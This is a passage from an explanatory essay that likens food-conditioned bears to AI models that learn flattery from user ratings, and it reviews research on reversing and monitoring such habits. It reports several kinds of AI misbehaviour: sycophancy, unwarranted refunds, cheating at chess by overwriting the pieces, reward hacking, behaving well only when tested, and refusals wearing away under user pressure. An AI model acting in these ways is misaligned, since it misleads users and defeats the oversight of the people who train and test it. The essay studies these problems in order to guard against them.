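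Failure rates also depend on the software around the model. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, failed 69.6% of the time in Hermes-Agent and 20.7% in OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed 37.5% of the time in Hermes-Agent and 76.2% in OpenClaw. Each model's weights were the same in both programs, so testing a model by itself is a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave. Jain and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 4 Scout became 25 percentage points more sycophantic when given students' full conversations, but did not change significantly when given their profiles. They suggest that Llama may write poor profiles.

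The newest models may have fixed part of the problem. GPT-6-Sol's results are encouraging, but both refund studies predate its release. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, still gave unsafe answers in every customer-service case that included memories.

### One user's agent and everybody's

When a personal agent learns to agree with its owner, the owner both supplies the reward and bears most of the harm. But because there are no other users whose preference for candour could offset the owner's liking for agreement, the agent can become much more inclined to agree than a model trained on everyone's ratings.

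In *Learning on the Job* (2026), customer-service agents with fixed weights share a memory of past interactions. Each agent can search it before completing a task, save a lesson for future agents and report which entries were relevant. If one agent learned that refunds bring high ratings and saved that lesson, other agents could read it before serving their next customers.

This is probably the closest to a fed bear of the arrangements described so far. One person's reaction can quickly affect how the agents treat strangers, and a search for similar cases can retrieve that reaction without averaging it with thousands of others.

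Keeping users' memories apart inside a shared store is difficult. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a store that reserved seven of every ten places for the current user's own preferences, but some of the agents' failures still involved applying another user's preferences. Stricter filtering of what went into the store could leave agents without useful guidance.

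## Whether conditioned behaviour in a model can be undone

Unlike a ranger dealing with a bear that people have fed, a developer can keep a copy of a model from before it picked up a bad habit. This is the main reason to doubt that removal is the only cure for a conditioned model. Restoring the copy doesn't always work, and there is usually an easier remedy. The developer can also give the model new instructions, delete its notes, train it further or retire it.

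### New instructions and deleted notes

OpenAI used an instruction to suppress a harmless but persistent habit in its models. From GPT-5.1 onwards, they increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this largely to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward signal for that personality, which came from OpenAI and not from users' ratings, happened to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added a standing instruction to keep them out.

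An instruction is quick to write, but it doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want it to mention goblins again. OpenAI's change to the system prompt during the GPT-4o episode also left the weights unchanged.

Telling a model not to do something can even trigger the behaviour if the wording resembles an instruction from its training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. During training, they told the model to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing, in the hope that it would behave this way only when told to. Without that instruction, nine of the ten models hardly ever called themselves Hitler. But when told never to adopt unexpected characters, the models called themselves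 Hitler in a substantial share of answers. The effect varied a lot between models, and few developers would train on such data, but the result is a good reason to test an instruction before relying on it.

If the habit comes from a stored note, the developer or user can delete the note. It is safer to open the file and check that the note is gone, because the agents that Mao and colleagues tested often left a claim in place when the user asked them to remove it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts deleting a note with removing a habit from the weights, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

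### Training the habit away

The best evidence on whether further training can reverse a habit comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also became malicious in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The model learned this behaviour by copying bad examples rather than by pleasing users, so the results may not fully apply to sycophancy.

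Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that misalignment caused by training on insecure code was surprisingly easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure examples and trained it on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, only 0.1% of its answers to a set of test prompts were still judged misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5%.

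The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples can apparently suppress the general malice but leave more of the original habit in place than secure code does. Wang and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that light training can fix every kind of misbehaviour.

This result is far more hopeful than that of Williams and colleagues, who found that safety data did little to stop a chatbot from encouraging harmful plans. The difference is probably that their simulated users were still rewarding the harmful answers, whereas OpenAI's researchers had stopped training on insecure code before they began the repair. If so, a developer has to remove the bad reward before trying to repair the model. Good examples also actively counter a habit, unlike the evenly balanced ratings in the earlier calculation,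 which left a flattering model just as flattering after retraining.

Later experiments confirmed that the repair works with other models and subjects. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) gave models bad examples from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries about sport. They then retrained each model on good examples from each combination in turn. Most sets of good examples brought misalignment close to zero, whatever the bad examples had been about.

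How quickly the repair works is less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover within about 40 safe examples and even to resist the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent speed disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. A repaired model therefore isn't necessarily immune, and retraining it on the same ratings would probably bring the unwanted behaviour back.

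### A repaired model can still misbehave in some contexts

The test prompts can also make a repair look more complete than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. The researchers then asked the same questions but told it to write its answer as text inside a Python program, a format that resembled the insecure-code examples. The rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41%.

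That rate is still very low, at about ten bad answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). But GPT-4o without any of this training gave none, and the bad answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. A company with millions of users would also see a fault this rare regularly if enough of them wrote the right kind of prompt.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start mostly hid the problem rather than solving it. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the usual test, but 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction. This matters for training on user reactions, where bad lessons would normally be mixed in with a great many good ones.

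In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem in models that had learned to cheat for reward in the kind of training environments the company uses for its own products. Ordinary safety training then made the models behave well in some contexts but not in others. This is stronger evidence than the insecure-code experiments that the problem could arise in practice, because nobody had written the bad examples by hand.

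Like the rats that stopped pressing a lever in only one chamber, the models seem to have learned to behave well only in a particular kind of conversation. Developers should therefore repeat the tests in the situations where the habit began. If a chatbot learned to flatter people in conversations about their relationships, finding no flattery in its answers to factual questions is weak evidence that it has stopped.

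### What a saved copy can and can't restore

Restoring a saved copy avoids this uncertainty if the copy predates the habit. Retraining can leave traces of the habit in situations nobody tested, whereas the restored weights never learned it. But the developer loses everything else the model has learned since, which is why OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 stopped at a version that was itself too flattering.

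Returning to an earlier copy of the model may lose little if the developer saves copies often and the model learns the wanted skill before the bad habit. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined emergent misalignment in 12 open models and found that this order was common. Stopping the training early avoided the misalignment in most cases where it occurred and kept more than 90% of the model's performance on the task it was learning. This seems less likely to help with sycophancy, because the same ratings may teach a model both to be pleasant and to flatter. There might be no saved copy that has learned to be pleasant without also learning to flatter.

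Someone also has to notice the fault in time. OpenAI first investigated ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when they had risen by 175%. The increase didn't look alarming, and the company found the cause only after GPT-5.4 had come out, by which time GPT-5.5 was already in training.

Frequent updates make a rollback harder, mainly because a habit can grow slightly with each one. A fault that appears in one version and persists is easier to trace. Suppose a company that releases several versions a day discovers such a fault after 800 versions. It can test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the start, and repeat, finding the first bad version in about ten tests. A habit that grew gradually has no clear starting point, and going back to a time when it was negligible could mean losing months of improvements.

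The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this kind of drift might happen in a coding assistant that updates its weights as people use it. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns that giving in tends to satisfy people, it may refuse less and less often. No single update would look like a mistake. When the assistant does harm, investigators would struggle to tell whether the original training or something it learned later was responsible.

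Undoing conditioned behaviour would be harder still if each user had a separate copy of the model that learned from them alone. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that nobody could fully test every copy after every change. They also warn that bad behaviour may persist long after the conversations that triggered it. Among other measures, they propose a circuit-breaker that pauses learning or rolls it back when a monitor can no longer predict how a system will change. This would limit how much the developer has to discard, but such monitors are still mostly a proposal.

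### How a habit passes to the next model

Replacing a model may not get rid of its habits, because developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. This probably helped ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to spread. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using its Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet as these mentions became more common under that personality during training, they increased by almost the same proportion without it. Some of the model's answers were then used in later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5.

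OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it still mentioned them more often than its predecessor. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Such a filter should work well on a habit of using particular words, but it wouldn't catch flattery as easily.

Filtering may fail even when it removes every visible trace of a habit. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a properly formatted sequence, they trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy also came to prefer owls, even though this training data contained only numbers. The effect, which they called subliminal learning, occurred when both models came from the same starting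 model, but not when, for example, one was GPT-4.1 and the other a Qwen model.

A hidden preference can survive several such steps. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to like owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the owl-loving model generated. They repeated this for ten generations, training each new copy on numbers from the one before. The first model mentioned owls every time the researchers asked it to choose an animal. The next generation did so 55.6% of the time, and after that the rate fell by about a tenth of its value per generation, reaching 21.1% in the tenth. The researchers followed three such chains but chose two of them because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers, so the average chain might preserve the preference less well.

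More worrying traits can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They then trained another copy of the original model on number sequences from the altered model, using both the numbers and the altered model's probabilities for each possible next piece of text. That copy tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original. Numbers from models not altered to cheat did not have this effect.

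It isn't clear how much of this would happen in a company's normal training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One model named the wolf as its favourite animal about half the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time without it, close to the 9% before training. The experiments with owls over ten generations and with chess also used LoRA, so they don't show that the effect occurs without it.

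Sycophancy can also pass to a successor without a hidden channel, and the evidence for this is more direct. Developers often train a model by giving it pairs of answers and teaching it to prefer one to the other. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preferred answers came from one model and the rejected answers from another. The more sycophantic the first model was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became, even though the data looked neutral. The ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained about 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. A developer who used a popular but flattering model's answers as the preferred ones could therefore pass on the flattery without including any obvious examples of it.

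A misaligned model can also pass on its faults when it grades another model's answers. Askin and colleagues had a new model write its own answers to harmless prompts, while a misaligned model scored each word only by how likely it would have been to write it. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave bad answers 7% of the time, the misaligned graders 83%, and the models they had graded 67%. When the prompts were maths problems, that last figure was only about 25%. The choice of prompts limits how much of the misalignment spreads, but it is safest to check a model for misalignment before using it to train another.

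Models could also pick up flattery from conversations with each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that models prone to flattery drew their conversation partners towards it. That influence ends with the conversation unless a developer later trains a model on the transcript, where the partner's flattering replies would also serve as examples.

Bear cubs whose mothers raid campgrounds can see the food and the campground, and they often learn to do the same. A new model, however, can apparently pick up a habit from a parent model's text even when the habit never appears in that text. In both cases, removing the parent doesn't remove the habit from offspring that have already learned it.

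### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. The first removal came in August 2025, when the company introduced GPT-5, and users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they argued that GPT-4o's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency made it uniquely valuable to them. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that it restored the model only for paying subscribers.

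On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Each day, 0.1% of users still chose the model, which is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. Some were furious at getting two weeks' notice. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026) found users planning protests outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, that others had begun building their own versions.

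OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o, but this was much less final than killing a bear, because software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. The retirement is also poor evidence that milder measures couldn't have fixed the model's flattery, because OpenAI didn't give flattery as the reason. It said that few people still used GPT-4o and that newer models offered what its users had asked for.

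People also object when the authorities kill fed animals, as the Butchulla people did on K'gari, but someone who objects may never have fed a dingo or enjoyed its begging. Those who protested about GPT-4o were mostly its users, and some may have been the ones who most enjoyed its flattery. Like a thumbs-up, their protests show how attached they were to it, but not whether it was good for them.

Users still had reasonable grounds to protest. Some relied on GPT-4o for creative work or had built accessibility tools around it, and a person can value warmth without wanting flattery. It was hard for OpenAI to remove the flattery and keep the warmth when the same users were asking for the whole model back.

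OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, leading to improvements in personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These settings at least leave the choice to each user, whereas the April 2025 update changed the model for everyone. But using this feedback also means that the tastes of GPT-4o's most loyal users influenced its successors, even if none of its text did. If those users liked flattery, retiring GPT-4o would not have removed the reward for flattery.

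## Which wildlife remedies have counterparts for AI

The table compares seven wildlife remedies with the AI measures that most resemble them. A "real" counterpart relies on the same mechanism as the wildlife remedy, but it may not work well.

| Wildlife remedy | AI counterpart | Does it work the same way? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing attractants | Keeping approval out of the reward, capping its weight, limiting what memory may store | Yes, the behaviour stops paying | Real |
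| Regulated feeding | Trained raters, delayed ratings | Someone controls the reward, but doesn't ration it | Partial |
| Educating or fining feeders | Warning users, discounting unreliable raters | Warnings do, but discounts act on the rating and not on the user | Partial |
| Aversive conditioning | Penalties, safety training | Low scores discourage behaviour, but a penalty is only a smaller reward | Partial |
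| Monitoring tagged animals | Repeated tests of a system that keeps learning | Yes, and testers can also copy and pause the system | Real |
| Translocation | Moving a model to another use | No, it amounts to a removal plus a new release | None |
| Removal | Rollback or retirement | Yes, and it also leaves the source of the habit in place | Real |

### Locking up approval

Securing food has the closest counterpart in AI, which is leaving user approval out of the reward. Training then no longer favours an answer just because people like it. A developer can do this far more thoroughly than a town can secure its garbage. Even with free bear-resistant bins, many homes in Durango still left garbage within reach, but a developer only has to change a program to leave thumbs-up clicks out of training.

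The biggest difference between a fed bear and a flattering chatbot is that the chatbot's developer controls the reward. A park doesn't control the food in its visitors' bags, and a bear that finds a sandwich gets the whole reward at once. A thumbs-up doesn't affect the model unless the developer decides to use it, and the developer also decides how much it counts. Users therefore don't have to solve the collective action problem that campers face. They can keep clicking, and blaming them for a sycophantic model makes much less sense than blaming campers for a food-conditioned bear.

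Capping the weight of approval is a weaker version of the same remedy. In the earlier example, a 60–40 preference for the agreeable answer gave it an advantage of 0.405, and training at β = 0.1 made the model agree 98% of the time. If approval makes up only a tenth of the reward and nothing else favours either answer, the advantage shrinks to about 0.04 and the model agrees 60% of the time. At three tenths, it agrees 77% of the time. If another signal, such as accuracy, favours the candid answer by more than the remaining advantage, training makes the model more candid.

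Even a small weight can be unsafe, though. In Meta's live test, goodbyes rose about three fifths as much with a weight of 0.1 on hearts as with a weight of 0.3.

User approval can also shape a model by other routes, much as animals can still feed from fruit trees after the bins are locked. A developer may drop thumbs-up clicks from training but still release whichever version brings the most people back, or train on answers from an older model that flattered people.

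For agents with memory, the equivalent is to restrict what they may store. The customer-service agents in *Learning on the Job* could save a lesson only after a task had ended and they had received a verdict on it, and the software discarded anything they tried to save mid-conversation. An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid, but not its guess at what would have been right. Automatic filters then rejected malicious or low-value entries. Rules like these should keep out many of the opinions that users merely assert, although a verdict based on the customer's satisfaction would again reward flattery.

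### What developers now do with ratings

Developers have not generally kept users' approval out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in its consumer products, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. The article doesn't specify whether the ratings serve as a reward or only help staff find bad answers. Cursor trains directly on users' reactions, whereas the Meta team behind the AI characters uses them only to help rank candidate answers.

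After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI kept using user feedback but said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release. Under the new rule, the testers' unease about the April 2025 update could have stopped its release.

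### The cost of ignoring approval

A company that leaves approval out of the reward may lose users. In the experiment with live chats about personal conflicts, people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that took their side. If one company stopped flattering people, some might switch to a rival that still did, just as bears can still feed at the next tent when one camper locks all the food away.

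OpenAI has felt this pressure. The Decoder reports that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, citing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". In early December, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). Under such pressure, a manager would understandably hesitate to give up anything that users like. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose flattery, since it can also attract users with better answers.

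Competition makes the choice expensive, but even a company that acts alone can protect a great many people, because its decision covers all its users. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so regulators would also find them easier to watch than Yosemite's millions of visitors.

Companies may also lose less user approval and engagement than they fear. In the shopping experiment, people liked the more honest chatbot almost as much as the less honest one, even before they knew how their purchase had turned out. Meta's AI characters mostly became more engaging with each version, although Meta didn't use users' reactions as a direct reward. Its annotators were still rewarding engaging answers, however.

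### Why keep user feedback at all?

Park managers who want visitors to stop feeding bears still want them to report sightings. User feedback is also useful to AI developers. A thumbs-down usually points to a real fault, and OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that real use reveals subtle changes in a model that the company's tests miss.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully in training, but has much more trouble simulating the programmer. Any mistake in the simulation becomes a mistake in what the model learns. Training on real users' reactions avoids that problem, even if it brings others.

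*Learning on the Job* measured how much an agent can gain from feedback. Its agents attempted each of 97 banking tasks four times and could look up about 700 policy documents. With Mistral Large, an open model, an agent that learned only whether it had succeeded or failed solved 1.6 times as many tasks as one without memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, it solved 2.6 times as many, including 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. Corrections also raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%.

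The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The agents also met the same tasks repeatedly, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. More importantly, a passing result depended on whether the bank's database ended up in the correct state. A customer who wanted an improper refund might have been delighted with an answer that failed the test. The experiment is therefore a good argument for learning from outcomes, but not for training on approval.

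A developer can keep most of the benefit of user ratings by treating them as reports of possible problems. If many people click thumbs-down on answers about tax, someone should check whether the answers are wrong and correct any that are. This takes more work than feeding the clicks into a reward model, but it means a correct answer isn't automatically penalised for annoying a user.

### Controlling who gives the reward

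At Monkey Mia, staff decide who feeds the dolphins, when and how much. A developer that replaces the public's clicks with ratings from trained people similarly controls who rewards the AI. It can tell raters to check facts, mark down flattery and ignore whether an answer shares their politics, none of which casual users have agreed to do.

But limiting the amount of fish was probably an important part of the remedy too, because the dolphins still had to hunt. A model trained on ratings has no comparable source of reward apart from its raters, so whatever they reward by mistake will shape its behaviour. Regulated feeding therefore has only a partial counterpart in AI, unless the developer also caps the weight of the ratings.

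Trained raters can share a bias just as users can, perhaps because they work under the same stress. The usual quality checks flag raters who disagree with their colleagues. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that such checks would therefore miss a bias that nearly all raters shared.

Developers can delay the rating, an option dolphin feeders don't have. An animal that gets a fish a month after behaving well won't connect the two, but a training program can match a rating to the stored answer however late the rating arrives. But the records of Claude's users suggest that some people never find out how good the advice they received was.

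### Warning users and discounting unreliable raters

A chatbot could display a notice asking people to rate answers on whether they were correct, not whether they were pleasant. This is the equivalent of a sign beside a dumpster, and the results from Aspen suggest it would have little effect. People who know they are leaving garbage out can at least decide to stop, but someone who thinks the chatbot's praise is accurate would follow the notice and still click thumbs-up.

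Fines have a less exact counterpart. A developer can give less weight to users whose ratings seem unreliable, but those users won't change their behaviour if they don't know about it. Reducing their weight is therefore closer to locking one household's bin than to fining the household.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of such a filter in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a program to recognise offensive messages, using labels from simulated users. The program misclassified 4% of new messages when all the users were honest, and 31% when half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

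To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts and repeatedly trained a program on all but one of them. They then compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. They removed all data from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, and only the labels that disagreed from everyone else. This reduced the error rate to 12%, not far from the 8% they got by removing every troll's data when they knew exactly who the trolls were. Checking each label without considering who had supplied it reduced the rate only to 19%.

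The filter failed against trolls who submitted only subtly offensive messages and marked them all as safe. Without any filter, the error rate was 21%. None of the six methods lowered it, and five raised it, including the best one from the previous test, which raised it to 28%. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because there were no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. Flattery could cause similar trouble, because if hardly anyone marks flattering answers down, a filter has little to compare the high ratings with.

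These tests were small, with 200 messages and about ten from each user. The researchers also tried a simpler comparison on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Again, taking a person's other messages into account made it easier to spot the bad ones.

A more recent method, described in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), estimates how reliable each rater is from several people's ratings of the same answers. It starts with a guess about which answer in each pair is better, estimates how often each rater picks the better one, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agree. Under the paper's formula, a pair on which five equally reliable raters all agree counts about 1.7 times as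 much as one on which they split three to two.

On a collection of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. This was partly because it treated 29% of the comparisons as ties and left them out, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. This is a sensible way to handle carelessness, but the method assumes that each pair has a true preference behind the noisy ratings and infers it from the raters' choices. If nine raters in ten consistently prefer flattery, it will rate flattery as better and the tenth rater as unreliable. It will also give the most weight to the flattering answers that everybody liked.

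Applying this to ordinary users would be harder still. Huang and colleagues found that the raters with very low reliability scores were mostly people who had rated too few answers for a stable estimate, and most chatbot users rate very few answers. Privacy rules that protect users can also make it hard to notice when one person repeatedly rewards flattery. Anthropic, for example, removes the user's ID from a rating before using it and doesn't combine the rating with the person's other conversations.

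A developer can't easily avoid inconsistent ratings by screening raters on personal traits. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether raters' demographic, psychological and behavioural traits predicted inconsistency. The effects were too small to be useful for screening or weighting. Consistency seemed to depend on the combination of person and subject, so someone might rate medical answers consistently but not political ones.

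Something closer to a fine is possible with paid raters, who know the rules and want to keep their influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a system that gives raters more or less weight according to their past accuracy, so they have little to gain from misreporting. A more accurate newcomer can overtake an established rater fairly quickly. In simulations, the system's chance of choosing the most accurate rater rose from an equal chance for each rater to over 90% with full feedback on accuracy, and to nearly 80% with less feedback. But accuracy has to be measurable, and judgments about whether someone needed encouragement or criticism can't be checked against known correct answers.

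Ordinary thumbs-up clicks are mostly sincere, but raters may also try to exploit the way a developer combines ratings. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that people who understand the method can have a reason to misstate their preferences, because an exaggerated vote may move the model further toward what they want.

The developer can cheat as well. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) examines how the person collecting ratings can steer what a model learns without altering or inventing any ratings. The collector keeps the raters, the items and the number of ratings the same, but uses the raters' past judgements to choose who rates what. For example, a company could send answers that praise its products to the people most likely to approve of them, and every rating would still be honest. Control over the reward lets a developer keep flattery out, but users then have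 to trust the developer's choices.

### Why a penalty is only a smaller reward

If a bear finds food in a dumpster and gets hit by a rubber bullet somewhere else, it can learn from both. It may become wary of the person with the gun and still visit the dumpster at night.

Training a language model on scores doesn't involve these two separate experiences. Training depends only on the differences between answers' scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. In the 60–40 example, subtracting 0.405 from the agreeable answer has the same effect as adding 0.405 to the candid one. The agreement penalty described earlier is therefore as much the equivalent of removing the food as it is a punishment. A developer can apply it to every flattering answer that a detector finds, whereas a park can't follow every bear to every dumpster.

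Penalties work on AI models. Cursor stopped its model from making broken tool calls by counting them as failures. But as with bears, penalties work poorly while the original reward is still available. Officials in Spain hazed one bear for years while the village's fruit stayed on the trees. Safety data likewise did little for the chatbot in the therapy experiment while simulated users still rewarded harmful answers. A model may also learn to avoid the behaviour only in particular situations, as the Whistler bears may have done.

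### Testing a system that keeps learning

A tracking collar lets a ranger see whether a bear is spending more time in town. Similarly, repeated tests can show whether an AI system's behaviour is changing as people use it. A frozen model without memory doesn't need these tests because use doesn't change it.

Since nobody could fully test every user's copy after every change, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting copies of the system interact with simulated users over many sessions before release. At regular intervals, testers would switch off each copy's learning and measure its abilities and tendencies before letting it continue. They could use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how the system will change next. Wildlife managers can't do anything like this, because they can't copy a cub and give each copy different experiences.

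Switching off learning during the tests also deals with a problem raised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A system that learns from everything might learn to recognise tests and behave well only in them. The simulated conversations could still give it some practice at recognising tests, so the testers would have to make them realistic.

Even a large set of simulations may miss the history that leads to unwanted behaviour. Two copies of a system that start out almost identical could come to behave differently, much as small errors ruin a long-range weather forecast. Some habits may also develop only after an unusual series of conversations, then grow stronger as users reward them. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a single bad run shows that a system can go wrong, but no number of good runs can rule it out. How serious this is for real systems is an open question.

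The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several rules for systems already in use. Developers could log what the system learns, limit how far it may drift from the version that passed its tests, and retest it automatically if it exceeds the limit. They could also try to keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. Perhaps most ambitiously, they could find the parts of the network that produce refusals and check after each batch of updates that they still work. This could catch a problem before it affects the model's answers, but the tools for it don't exist yet. The other proposals aren't fully developed either.

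### When to accept an update

Tests are only useful if someone acts on them. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when a developer can safely accept a change that an agent proposes to its own instructions, code or tools, with the underlying model left as it was. Such changes usually come from studying failures, so the danger is that they fix those failures and spoil something that used to work. The basic result is

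overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

Z is the share of tasks the current agent fails, and L is the part of the overall gain that comes from doing better on those tasks. δ is the largest average change the developer will tolerate on tasks that used to go well. The developer should accept the update only if L is larger than (1 − Z) × δ.

Suppose each task is scored from 0 to 1, the agent fails on 20% of tasks, and the developer sets δ at 0.02. In the worst case, the update loses 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 on the tasks the agent used to do well. If it improves the failed tasks by 0.1 on average, L is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the agent's average score rises by at least 0.004. A real test needs a further margin for measurement error. As an agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains can become too small for this rule to confirm.

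The rule is a good defence against accidental damage, but it limits only the average loss, so some users can still be harmed. If the update cuts the score by 0.5 on 2% of the tasks that used to go well and doesn't change the rest, the average drop is 0.01, which is within the limit, and the developer accepts the update. The chatbot that learned to give bad advice to 2% of its users could pass in the same way. To catch this, a developer would have to identify vulnerable groups and test the chatbot's behaviour towards them separately.

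The score also has to measure the right thing. If it measures user approval, the rule will reliably accept updates that please people more. Cai and colleagues mention a system, MOSS, that asks the user before adopting a change and goes back to the old version if the new one fails a health check. Asking the user is sensible when a change might break their software, but it is a poor safeguard against flattery.

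### Outside supervisors

A supervisor other than the user can also watch the agent as it learns. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to supervise agents that train themselves on coding problems. One part of the agent sets a problem, another tries to solve it, and a program checks the solution. The supervisor comments on each stage without giving the right answer, and a summary of its comments goes into the agent's instructions for the next round.

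One of the safety tests used the cases in which memories of high ratings can lead an agent to take actions such as giving unwanted refunds. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model avoided these actions 61% of the time before training itself and 34% afterwards. With a fixed set of written instructions, it avoided them 44% of the time, and with the supervisor 73%. The supervised model also complied with fewer harmful requests, and its coding and maths scores changed by less than one percentage point.

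The benefit varied a great deal. On the same test, the supervisor made no difference in a three-billion-parameter model and recovered only about half of what self-training had lost in a seven-billion-parameter one. Reviewing the agent more often added little. Nobody was rating these agents as they learned, so the experiment doesn't show that a supervisor could counteract approval from millions of users. The supervisor's own training might also have taught it to favour flattery, in which case it would reinforce the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

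### Moving and removing a model

Rangers move a bear because the alternative is often to kill it, but a developer has no such reason to move a model. If a company takes a flattering model out of its chatbot and uses it to sort invoices, it has made two separate decisions, to remove the model from one product and to release it in another. The model may well be harmless with invoices, where there is nobody to flatter. But its weights haven't changed, so the habit could return as soon as someone asks it to answer a supplier's emails. The developer has to test it for the new use as carefully as any other model.

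Removal has a counterpart for AI, since a company can withdraw a model from its chatbot. In one respect this works better than killing a bear, because it removes the model from every conversation there at once, while killing one bear leaves all the others that have learned to raid campgrounds. As with bears, though, a replacement can pick up the same habit if the reward hasn't changed.

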